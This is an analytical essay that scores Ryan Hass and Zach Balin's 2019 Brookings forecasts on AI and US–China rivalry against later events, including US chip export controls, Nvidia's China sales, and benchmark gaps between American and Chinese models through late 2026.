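# Hass and Balin's 2019 Brookings forecasts on AI and US–China rivalry, assessed

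## What the 2019 essay predicted and how it can be checked

In January 2019 the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, published the essay *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* by Ryan Hass and Zach Balin. Hass and Balin expected AI to strain relations between the two countries. They also expected the United States and China to pull ahead of other countries without either dominating the other. They thought both would lose by adopting a zero-sum framing, which treats every gain by one country as a loss for the other.

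According to his Brookings staff biography (*Ryan Hass*), Hass was a diplomat in Beijing and then, from 2013 to 2017, director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia at the National Security Council, which advises the US president. He now directs Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center, where Balin was a senior research assistant and project manager.

### The setting

Hass and Balin opened their essay with the March 2016 match in which a Google program beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go. They estimated that more than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese. They quoted the technologist Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote that the match set off an "artificial intelligence fever" in China.

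A little over a year later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the goals were to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Hass and Balin described the last goal more mildly, as becoming "a global leader". The State Council also wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other gaps.

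The size targets are easy to check because they give a number and a date, which Hass and Balin did not do for most of what they expected. China's industry minister put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target. A ministry official repeated the figure this month in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) and put the number of AI companies at over 6,600. These are the government's own numbers, and the size of an industry is weak evidence about who leads in the technology.

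Washington had reacted to the plan, and to Chinese industrial policy more broadly, by trying to slow China down. Hass and Balin listed tighter screening of foreign investment, scrutiny of academic exchanges, tariffs, more prosecutions for economic espionage and more money for counter-intelligence. The two governments were also fighting a trade war and competing over standards and overseas markets for 5G, then a new generation of mobile networks. American officials were calling all this a new Cold War and an "arms race". Hass and Balin thought that language would do the United States more harm than good. Pascal and Hwang (2019) also objected to it that December in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, calling for a mix of competition and cooperation instead.

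### The argument

Hass and Balin accepted that the United States should vigorously protect its most valuable technology, but they opposed decoupling, meaning deliberately cutting the trade, investment, research and supply links between the two countries' technology sectors. They argued that American innovation had come to depend on a technology sector deeply entangled with China's through jointly written papers and joint venture-capital investments. Drawing on an argument by Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks in *Foreign Affairs*, they warned that separating the American sector would cede ground to Chinese competitors, slow breakthroughs, weaken American firms and raise prices for American consumers. They preferred what former defence secretary Robert Gates had called a "small yard, high fence", which meant protecting a few key technologies very strictly and leaving the rest open.

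The United States and China both had research expertise, deep pools of capital, abundant data, mostly supportive policy and fiercely competitive companies, and Hass and Balin thought no other country would soon match that combination. About half of the roughly 4,500 companies working with AI operated in the United States and a third in China. The essay also cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the two countries would take 70 percent of AI's economic gains by 2030. If both countries are exploring the same frontier at the same time, each can learn from the other, and a zero-sum framing discourages them from doing so.

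The middle of the essay covers four areas in which the two countries would clash or could cooperate.

- **Military.** Each side's precautions already made the other feel less safe. Hass and Balin feared that AI in weapons would sharpen this, and that a confrontation, say in the South China Sea, could escalate before humans had agreed how to stay in control of the decisions. They suggested that the two governments start on limits, with the Chemical Weapons Convention as one source of lessons.
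- **Trade.** Competition might split the world into two technological spheres. Europe, the Americas and Australia would mostly use American technology, and Asia, Africa and the Middle East Chinese technology. Both countries' companies would then have less room to grow.
- **Politics.** Either country might use AI to interfere in the other's domestic affairs. Hass and Balin took Russia's interference in the 2016 US election as a possible proof of concept, and noted that no public evidence showed China doing anything similar. They also expected friction if China exported its methods of surveillance.
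- **Society.** As leaders in AI, both countries would be among the first to face its disruptions, including job losses, for which they cited estimates from 10 percent of American jobs to half. Here they saw the most room for cooperation, in health care, weather modelling, energy use and standards for products such as driverless cars.

Hass and Balin made four recommendations. Leaders should reassure each other with a joint statement of aims. Americans should keep a sense of perspective about Chinese researchers, who were not "ten-foot-tall giants". The United States should invest in its strengths, which Hass and Balin took to be education, immigration and capital. It should also work with allies, partly to align their export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. Although Hass and Balin opposed decoupling, they wanted coordinated controls on technology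 with both civilian and military uses. The existence of American limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China, in force since October 2022, therefore does not by itself contradict their advice. Whether the limits fit that advice depends on how wide a range of technology they now cover.

### Sorting the claims

The essay contains forecasts that something will happen, which events can confirm, and warnings that something could happen, sometimes only under a stated condition. It also contains one claim that the United States will hurt itself if it takes a particular action.

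| Kind | Claim | How firmly Hass and Balin put it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | No other country catches up with the United States or China in technology or national power | "likely will" |
| Forecast | Neither country can dominate the other or impose its will on it | "will not", at least in peacetime |
| Forecast | AI strains the relationship and also opens room for cooperation | "will create" |
| Forecast | Many US–China conversations about managing AI begin outside government channels | "likely will" |
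| Warning | Separate American and Chinese technological spheres emerge | "risks leading to" |
| Warning | Beijing presses Chinese firms to buy domestic components | "could, in the future" |
| Warning | A military confrontation escalates quickly because of AI | "an acute risk" |
| Warning | AI makes foreign interference in elections more intrusive | "may enable" |
| Conditional claim | Decoupling harms the United States itself | "would do just that" |

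The table excludes the essay's recommendations because events cannot make a statement like "leaders should reassure each other" true or false. Events can only show whether anyone took the advice, and perhaps whether things went better where someone did.

The warning about domestic components comes from a list of China's handicaps, so Hass and Balin were suggesting both that Beijing might press Chinese firms to use such components and that the firms would suffer for it. The first could happen without the second. The forecast about conversations described something already partly visible. Hass and Balin pointed to the Chinese company Baidu, which had just joined the Partnership on AI, a US-based group that works on good practice.

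### What Hass added in March

Hass discussed the essay at a public panel in Washington on 12 March 2019, and was blunter there than in print. Brookings published the transcript as *How China and the U.S. Are Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He said AI would be "an accelerant of rivalry and tension rather than a shock absorber" because it would aggravate existing quarrels. He immediately added that anyone who saw only this would miss the big picture, and that policymakers had to separate the areas of friction from the areas where both sides could gain. He called the new period "competitive interdependence", meaning that the two countries are rivals but depend on each other enough that unchecked rivalry would hurt both.

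Hass was also more cautious about predicting the outcome at the event than he and Balin had been in the essay. When an audience member hoped that other countries might keep up, Hass said he hoped so too, and that the widening gap was only an observation from the information available. Asked about China's plan to lead the world by 2030, he said that China had spent massively on both rail technology and commercial aircraft but had become a leader only in rail. He called for "a little bit of modesty" about anyone's ability to foresee the outcome. When the moderator asked what AI would look like in five to ten years, Hass made no prediction and named three American policies to watch: science education, immigration, and the ties between government, laboratories and companies. Robb Gordon, a lawyer for Intel, which helped to pay for the event, was less cautious. He said that China would keep pushing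 towards home-grown technology in every sector and that this was "not going to change". Hass and Balin had mentioned something close to this only as a possibility.

### Why scoring is hard

Later the same year, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been. He wrote *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy. He found little he could learn from, and most of the reasons he gave also apply to Hass and Balin's forecasts.

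One problem is vague wording. Muehlhauser's example is a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. "Catch up" and "dominate" are vague in the same way. Another problem is the lack of stated confidence. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50 percent confidence, but badly if she claimed 90 percent.

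The forecast should also be judged against what a reasonably informed person would have said at the time. Hass told the Brookings audience that "many people" had observed that the two countries were racing ahead. If so, he and Balin deserve only modest credit for being right about it. They deserve even less for saying that AI would create both stress and "opportunities for potential collaboration", since it is difficult to imagine two large powers with no potential opportunities to collaborate.

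Hindsight could also bias which of the 2019 claims get checked. Muehlhauser complained that people who think long-range forecasting works list old forecasts that look prescient, while people who doubt it list failures. Someone who wants to show that Hass was prescient can quote the "accelerant" line. China Daily's report on the panel gave space to his hope that the two societies would learn from each other. An assessment can avoid this bias by fixing its list of claims before looking at the evidence and keeping the awkward ones.

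The lack of dates makes the forecasts hard to score. Hass and Balin wrote that no country would catch up "in the AI age", which has no end, so the claim could be proved wrong at any time but never finally confirmed. They also warned of things that "could" happen. One occurrence would confirm such a warning, but nothing could refute it. A simple count of hits and misses would therefore overstate their accuracy, because the warnings can only add hits.

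### What "likely" is worth

Two of the four forecasts use the word "likely", which can be given a numerical range. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent. Hass, a former National Security Council official, would have read many documents written to that standard, but the 2019 essay was not one of them, and other bodies use the word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) gives 60 to 90 percent for NATO and 66 to 100 percent for the UN's climate panel. The climate panel's scale does not include "can" or "could", although the panel's authors use both words repeatedly.

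Ordinary readers interpret such words even more loosely. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent on average when the official numbers were not shown, and by 66 percent when the numbers appeared in brackets after each phrase. Professionals do somewhat better with "likely". In a CIA survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, respondents broadly agreed about what it meant, but not about "possible", "might" or "many". The disagreement about "many" makes it harder to check the forecast that "many" conversations likely would begin outside government.

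The Brier score turns a probability and an outcome into a mark. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better. Suppose that the event is "no third country catches up by a given date" and that "likely" meant 70 percent. If the event happened, the score is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If it did not, the score is 0.70² = 0.49. The ends of the official range give quite different marks:

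| "Likely" read as | Score if the event happened | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 80 percent | 0.04 | 0.64 |

An uninformed forecaster who says 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the predicted event happens. A correct forecast by Hass and Balin scores only slightly better than that on the lowest reading and comfortably better on the highest. The two scores differ by a factor of five.

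A single score is also weak evidence of skill. If 70 percent is exactly the right probability, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from guessing 50 percent with no knowledge. Distinguishing skill from luck takes a good number of forecasts, and here there are two. Muehlhauser was wary of inferring numbers from words and wanted more validation of the method before relying on it. The scores are best taken as an illustration of how much the result depends on how the essay's wording is interpreted.

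### What would count as evidence

Each claim can be checked by asking what evidence would support it, what would count against it, and whether enough time has passed to judge it. Some terms need defining first. The natural measures of whether a country has caught up are its frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and its compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run them). Open-weight models make this harder to measure, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. A company in a third country may do well with a model originally developed in China or the United States, but that would not show that its country had caught up.

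"Dominate" should mean more than "lead", because one country can have better models for years and still be unable to force the other to concede anything important. Talks between the two countries are usually classed as Track I if they are between governments, and Track II if they are between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments.

| Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it | Ready to judge in December 2026? |
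|---|---|---|---|
| No third country catches up | American and Chinese developers hold the top places in models and compute | A third country matches the weaker of the two with models of its own | Provisionally, as it has no end date |
| Neither dominates | Each can resist the other's pressure and impose costs in return | One gets lasting compliance on something that the other cares about | Provisionally, for the same reason |
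| Strain and room for cooperation | Disputes over AI, alongside actual joint work or agreements | Either half is missing | Yes, but the test is easy to pass |
| Talks begin outside government | Track II meetings on AI come before Track I talks | Officials go first | Yes, once official talks have started |
| Separate spheres | Countries line up with one supplier, and the systems do not work together | Countries buy from both | Partly, since a split comes by degrees |
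| Pressure to buy domestic components | Chinese authorities push firms away from foreign parts | Nothing can refute "could" | Yes, if it has happened |
| Military escalation | A confrontation in which AI sped up the escalation | Calm counts for little without a confrontation | Only if there has been one |
| Election interference | Documented foreign use of AI to sway voters | Again, nothing can refute "may" | Yes, if it has happened |
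| Decoupling harms the United States | American firms, research or consumers lose more than they would have otherwise | The losses are small, or gains elsewhere outweigh them | Partly, as decoupling is incomplete |

The prediction in the last row is the hardest to check because it requires a comparison with a United States that left the links intact, which nobody can observe. A chipmaker's lost sales in China are a cost, but they do not show whether Americans ended up worse off overall. A Chinese breakthrough after the controls might also have happened without them.

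## Chip export controls and the warning against decoupling

The export controls that the United States has imposed since October 2022 test both Hass and Balin's advice to restrict a few technologies tightly (a small yard with a high fence) and their claim that decoupling would hurt Americans. The controls also confirm the easier half of one forecast, that AI would strain US–China relations. In the 2025 Brookings essay collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Brookings scholar Melanie Sisson compared relations before October 2022 to a boulder rolling slowly downhill and wrote that the controls "pushed it over a cliff".

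### From the 2022 rules to remote access

The first rules limited a chip's processing speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, slowed the data links of its best products to get under the limits and kept selling to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover these versions. It also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its list of restricted companies. Factories now needed a licence to send these companies chips, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

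In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. It also claimed authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

The Biden administration's last and by far widest step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into tiers for chip licences and added controls on the trained parameters of some advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

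The Trump administration then tightened and later loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. In August it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into the regulations. To protect American buyers, it limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of its shipments to users in the United States, and production for China may not take factory capacity away from American orders.

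The latest rule covers chips that never enter China. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in Southeast Asian data centres full of chips they could not buy. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau also began requiring licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, and formally repealed the 2025 framework.

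Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the background.

Washington has tightened its export controls unevenly. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but two months later it suspended the change for a year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Morrison Foerster nonetheless sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

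### Whether the yard stayed small

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, adopted the phrase "small yard, high fence" and used it in a speech at Brookings in April 2023. He described the controls as tailored and denied that they amounted to a technology blockade. Hass disagreed, and in 2025 he called the regime "sweeping" and criticised Sullivan's stated aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible" over China. That aim gives officials no obvious reason to stop adding technologies to the controls.

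Sullivan's description has some merit. The list still consists mostly of one family of chips, the memory that goes with them, and the tools and software for making them. It excludes ordinary electronics, and even the November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

The controls look much larger when measured by their reach. American officials now follow a chip through foreign factories and into foreign data centres, and ask where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. The threshold for "significant" compute is also fairly low. Morrison Foerster give it as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 such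 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses to train a frontier model.

The export controls cover only a few products, but many activities depend on them. Gates's "small yard" could refer to either the number of products or the range of activities. The difference would hardly matter for most technologies, but it matters for AI because nearly every serious developer needs the products on this list.

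Hass and Balin also wanted allies to align their controls. The United States imposed its own controls first and negotiated with allies afterwards. In early 2023 it reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make machines that chip factories cannot easily replace. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Dutch government did the same for the more advanced of the machines that print circuits with deep ultraviolet light. It had already kept China from getting the best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and are made only in the Netherlands.

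This was close to what Hass and Balin had recommended, but the alignment is incomplete. ABC News reported last month that bills in the US Senate would compel both countries to match American restrictions. The United States has mostly acted alone in controlling the chips themselves, and when it tried to set global terms in January 2025, allied governments were among those that objected.

### Whether the controls held China back

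In the 2025 Brookings collection, Hass argued that the chip controls had not worked and had, if anything, been counterproductive, because they reduced Chinese firms' dependence on American products and galvanised a national campaign for self-reliance. He accepted that the campaign was older than the controls but held that its scale and speed had increased since October 2022. He also thought Washington had thrown away leverage. Threatening to cut off chips might have helped deter Beijing from attacking Taiwan, but Washington can no longer make that threat because it has already cut them off.

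He cited the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models as evidence that China had kept up its pace. This evidence is limited, because Chinese laboratories could be catching up and still be progressing more slowly than they would have with more chips.

Kyle Chan, a colleague of Hass at Brookings, told him on a June podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), that in the near term the controls limit compute and make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train large models at American scale. He largely agreed with Hass about the longer term. China is trying to reproduce at home an entire industry now spread over several countries, from lithography machines to specialised chemicals and design software.

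Chinese companies are wiring larger numbers of weaker chips together, making models that need less computing, and looking for production methods that avoid the Dutch machines. Chan doubted that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would ever match Nvidia chip for chip, but thought Chinese chips might be good enough, especially for running models rather than training them.

The available estimates support Chan on the shortage. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had 75 percent of the computing performance in their dataset and China had 15 percent, though the dataset misses many systems. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had a policy to defend, and his estimate is now more than a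 year old.

China has also obtained a lot of compute despite the export controls. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100-generation chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so this would be around a million chips, or fewer if many were newer models. That is several times Kessler's figure for Huawei's annual output. If the estimate is roughly right, part of what Hass saw as the failure of the controls was a failure to enforce them.

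Skeptics of the controls often cite DeepSeek. Sisson took the success of the Chinese company's R1 model in early 2025 as a warning that restrictions can achieve only so much. But DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, slowed-down chips that the October 2022 rules allowed. Its success is better evidence of what skilled engineers can do with chips just under the limit than of what they could do without Nvidia.

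All of these arguments depend on a comparison with a China that never faced the controls, and the timing makes that comparison especially hard. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules, and demand for AI chips then rose sharply worldwide. Chinese investment in chips would surely have risen even without the controls.

China's self-reliance in chips was also growing before the export controls. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), written by Gregory Allen for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, cited a Chinese industry estimate of domestic producers' share of the country's chip consumption. By that estimate, they supplied 29 percent in 2014 and were on course to supply 49 percent by the end of 2019, though mostly in simpler chips.

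R. David Edelman of MIT, the other guest on Hass's podcast, said Xi Jinping would have called for domestic chips in any case. He asked whether Xi would have found enough support at home for such a costly programme if the United States had not restricted sales. "We may never know," Edelman said. Hass's claim that the controls sped up the campaign is plausible, but nobody has a good way of measuring by how much.

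### What the controls cost American companies

Lost sales are the easiest harm to count, but at first there was little sign of them. Nvidia kept designing chips that complied with the controls, so its revenue from China rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports. The serious losses came with the ban on its H20 chip, when Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for unsold stock, and told investors to expect about $8 billion less in sales the following quarter.

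Licensed sales have not restored Nvidia's Chinese market. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*, 2026). Sales to China the next quarter were $2.4 billion (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026), about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia reported for data centres. The company then stopped shipping AI chips to China and left Chinese data centres out of its forecast. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

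Nvidia's data-centre revenue still more than doubled in a year, so losing sales in China has not stopped it growing. It may also have made up some of those sales elsewhere, because when factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand, Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers.

Other companies are now losing business as well. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the remote-access rule took effect in November. The delayed business may come back, and some of the companies losing business are not American.

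Hass and Balin's warning was about more than lost sales. As the essay predicted, American firms have lost ground to Chinese competitors, at least inside China, where domestic chipmakers now face far less competition from Nvidia. Nobody has isolated the effect on discoveries or prices, and chip controls alone may not be a fair test of the warning, which also covered joint research and investment. Chan gave a similar warning in June, that a crude separation of talent and research could backfire on the United States.

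An American official would weigh these costs against the value of hindering military uses of the chips, which is the aim of the controls and has no market price. The evidence supports the claim that decoupling hurts some American companies, but does not show that it leaves the country as a whole worse off.

### China's handicaps

The controls made much worse a handicap that Hass and Balin had listed, "a more restrictive global environment for acquiring cutting-edge technologies abroad". When they wrote, that mostly meant closer screening of investments and exports.

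Hass and Balin also warned that Beijing could press Chinese firms to buy domestic components, and in 2025 it did. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, weeks after Washington agreed to let the company sell the chip again. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

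It is less clear how much of this year's shortfall Beijing caused. The United States had approved up to 100,000 H200 chips for each Chinese company, but the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each. It did not say which government was holding back the rest.

Hass and Balin were right about the pressure, but whether it handicaps China depends on the time frame. A laboratory that must use weaker chips is at a disadvantage now, but the orders also give Chinese chipmakers customers and experience, which Hass later worried about. In 2019 he and Balin treated official pressure as a mistake Beijing might make, but American restrictions have since given Beijing a much better reason to apply it.

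The remaining economic handicap was a cycle of boom and bust in state-directed investment, and there have been some busts. A chip factory in Wuhan with a planned budget of about 128 billion yuan collapsed without producing chips commercially. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, defaulted on its debts in 2020. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was idle. These cases show large-scale waste but not a general bust, and good chips can be scarce even while data centres full of inferior ones sit unused.

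### The missing chips

Hass and Balin expected the United States and China to stay ahead because both had talent, capital and data. Their essay never mentions chips or compute, though it refers once to "components" and once to supply chains for information technology. The two countries were similar in the strengths they listed but far apart on chips, and the United States and its partners controlled most of what China lacked.

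This was already apparent in early 2019. Allen published his CNAS report on 6 February, within weeks of the Brookings essay, and named semiconductors as one of four Chinese weaknesses, along with top talent, technical standards and software platforms. He thought that, military uses aside, the semiconductor industry would probably become the focus of national competition over AI, because the most advanced work increasingly depended on specialised chips. He also noted that an American company designed most of the relevant processors and a Taiwanese one manufactured them.

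Allen drew on material that was already public. In 2018 American export restrictions nearly bankrupted ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. That November Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Chinese legislators that the country must learn from ZTE and stop depending on imported high-end chips. A Tsinghua University white paper contained the phrase "No chip, no AI", and the government's *Made in China 2025* programme already aimed to supply 80 percent of domestic chip demand by 2030.

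Allen had made four research trips to China in the second half of 2018, while Hass and Balin were writing a shorter essay about diplomacy, so I would not expect them to match his detail. But chips bear directly on their advice. If they had asked what belonged in the small yard, the obvious candidates would have been advanced chips and the machines that make them. They would then have had to consider how restricting so few goods could still divide the two countries' technology sectors.

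Some of Allen's forecasts were less accurate. He thought China had strong prospects in AI chips, better than in semiconductors generally, because a chip designed for AI could outperform a general-purpose one even if it was made in an older factory. His example was Google's first AI chip, which was built with technology already common in China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, did roughly achieve the manufacturing advances he reported it was hoping for. By August 2023, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. But Nvidia also made its chips more specialised for AI, and it kept its access to the best factories.

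## Whether the two countries stayed ahead of the rest and level with each other

Chips gave the United States an advantage that Hass and Balin had not counted, but Chinese developers built models close to the best American ones. No third country has matched either country. China's remaining gap is harder to measure because its size depends heavily on the test used.

### The rest of the field

Most counts of AI models by country rely on a list that the research group Epoch AI keeps by hand. It includes models that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or drew many citations. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses the list to attribute 50 notable models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and one each to France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong. A model counts for every country where one of its authors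 works, and a minor model counts as much as a major one. The counts also don't show which country's companies control the work. Google does much of its AI research in London, so some of the world's best researchers are in Britain but work for an American company.

Compute is even more concentrated. In the supercomputer dataset of Pilz and colleagues, all countries other than the United States and China together had only 10 percent of the computing performance. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though the count treats a small server building the same as a giant AI campus.

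American models also lead in independent rankings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. This month its ten highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth.

France's Mistral, which trains its own large models, is the strongest candidate for an exception to the two countries' lead. In March 2026 its best model scored 1,416 on Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Stanford HAI lists DeepSeek 8 points higher and Meta 81 points lower. The best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464, which was 48 points above Mistral's and 39 below the best American model. If these scores prove that China has caught up with the United States, they also prove that France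 is not far behind China. A better reason than the score gap to leave Mistral out of the leading group is that Arena mostly tests short conversations, and models with similar scores there can perform very differently on long technical tasks.

South Korea has five notable models, more than France, but none is near the top of the rankings. Four of the five came from the electronics group LG. In the United Arab Emirates, a university in Abu Dhabi and the local company G42 released K2 Think in 2025, a reasoning model that did well for its size. They built it on an open-weight model from China's Alibaba and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras.

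Hass and Balin's forecast was about technology in general, however, and Taiwan is ahead of both countries in making advanced chips. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The forecast has held for models and total compute, but it would fail if "technological development" included every technology that AI depends on.

### The gap between the best models

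In the 2025 Brookings collection, Hass wrote that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, and that "this will be the new normal." The figures match those in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, which took them from the Arena leaderboard. The best American model scored 1,385 points on the leaderboard in February 2025, and the best Chinese model scored 1,362.

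Arena scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. The usual formula for the higher-rated model's expected share of the votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in points. With a difference of 23 points, voters should prefer the American model about 53 percent of the time. In January 2024 the gap was a little over 100 points, which gives an expected share of about 65 percent.

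Expressing the gap as a percentage of the score is misleading because the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, its predictions would not change, but the 1.7 percent gap would become 1 percent. The scores can also change later. In its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI used a version of the leaderboard that corrects for style, such as answer length and formatting, and put the gap for the same month at 5 points, or 0.4 percent. It also cited research suggesting that developers can improve their Arena scores by adapting to the platform, without making their models generally more capable.

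The best example of two measures giving different results comes from October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with a harder version. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Artificial Analysis had added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three others. For the first time, most of the index came from tests whose questions or answers are private.

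One explanation is that Chinese developers had tuned their models to the public tests, which are easier to train for than private ones. Another is that the new index gives more weight to long tasks that models carry out on their own, and American models may really be better at these. 祁 favours the second explanation and thinks the new index is fairer.

The results of one of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, complicate both explanations, because a Chinese model beat one of Google's best even though the test is private and its tasks are realistic. The test measures whether the people who maintain a software project would accept a model's changes. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7 percent.

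Other measures had shown the gap narrowing until the autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence found a record low in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported another record low in October, less than three weeks before the new index appeared.

| Measure | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
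| Arena, as published in 2025 | February 2025 | 23 points (1.7%) |
| Arena, as restated in 2026 | February 2025 | 5 points (0.4%) |
| Arena | March 2026 | 39 points (2.7%) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, old index | October 2026 | 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis, new index | October 2026 | 12 points (21%) |
| Artificial Analysis, new index | December 2026 | 18 points (28%) |

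The last row compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, now at 47, with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. New American releases therefore account for some of the growth since October.

The gap is easier to interpret in months than in points. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

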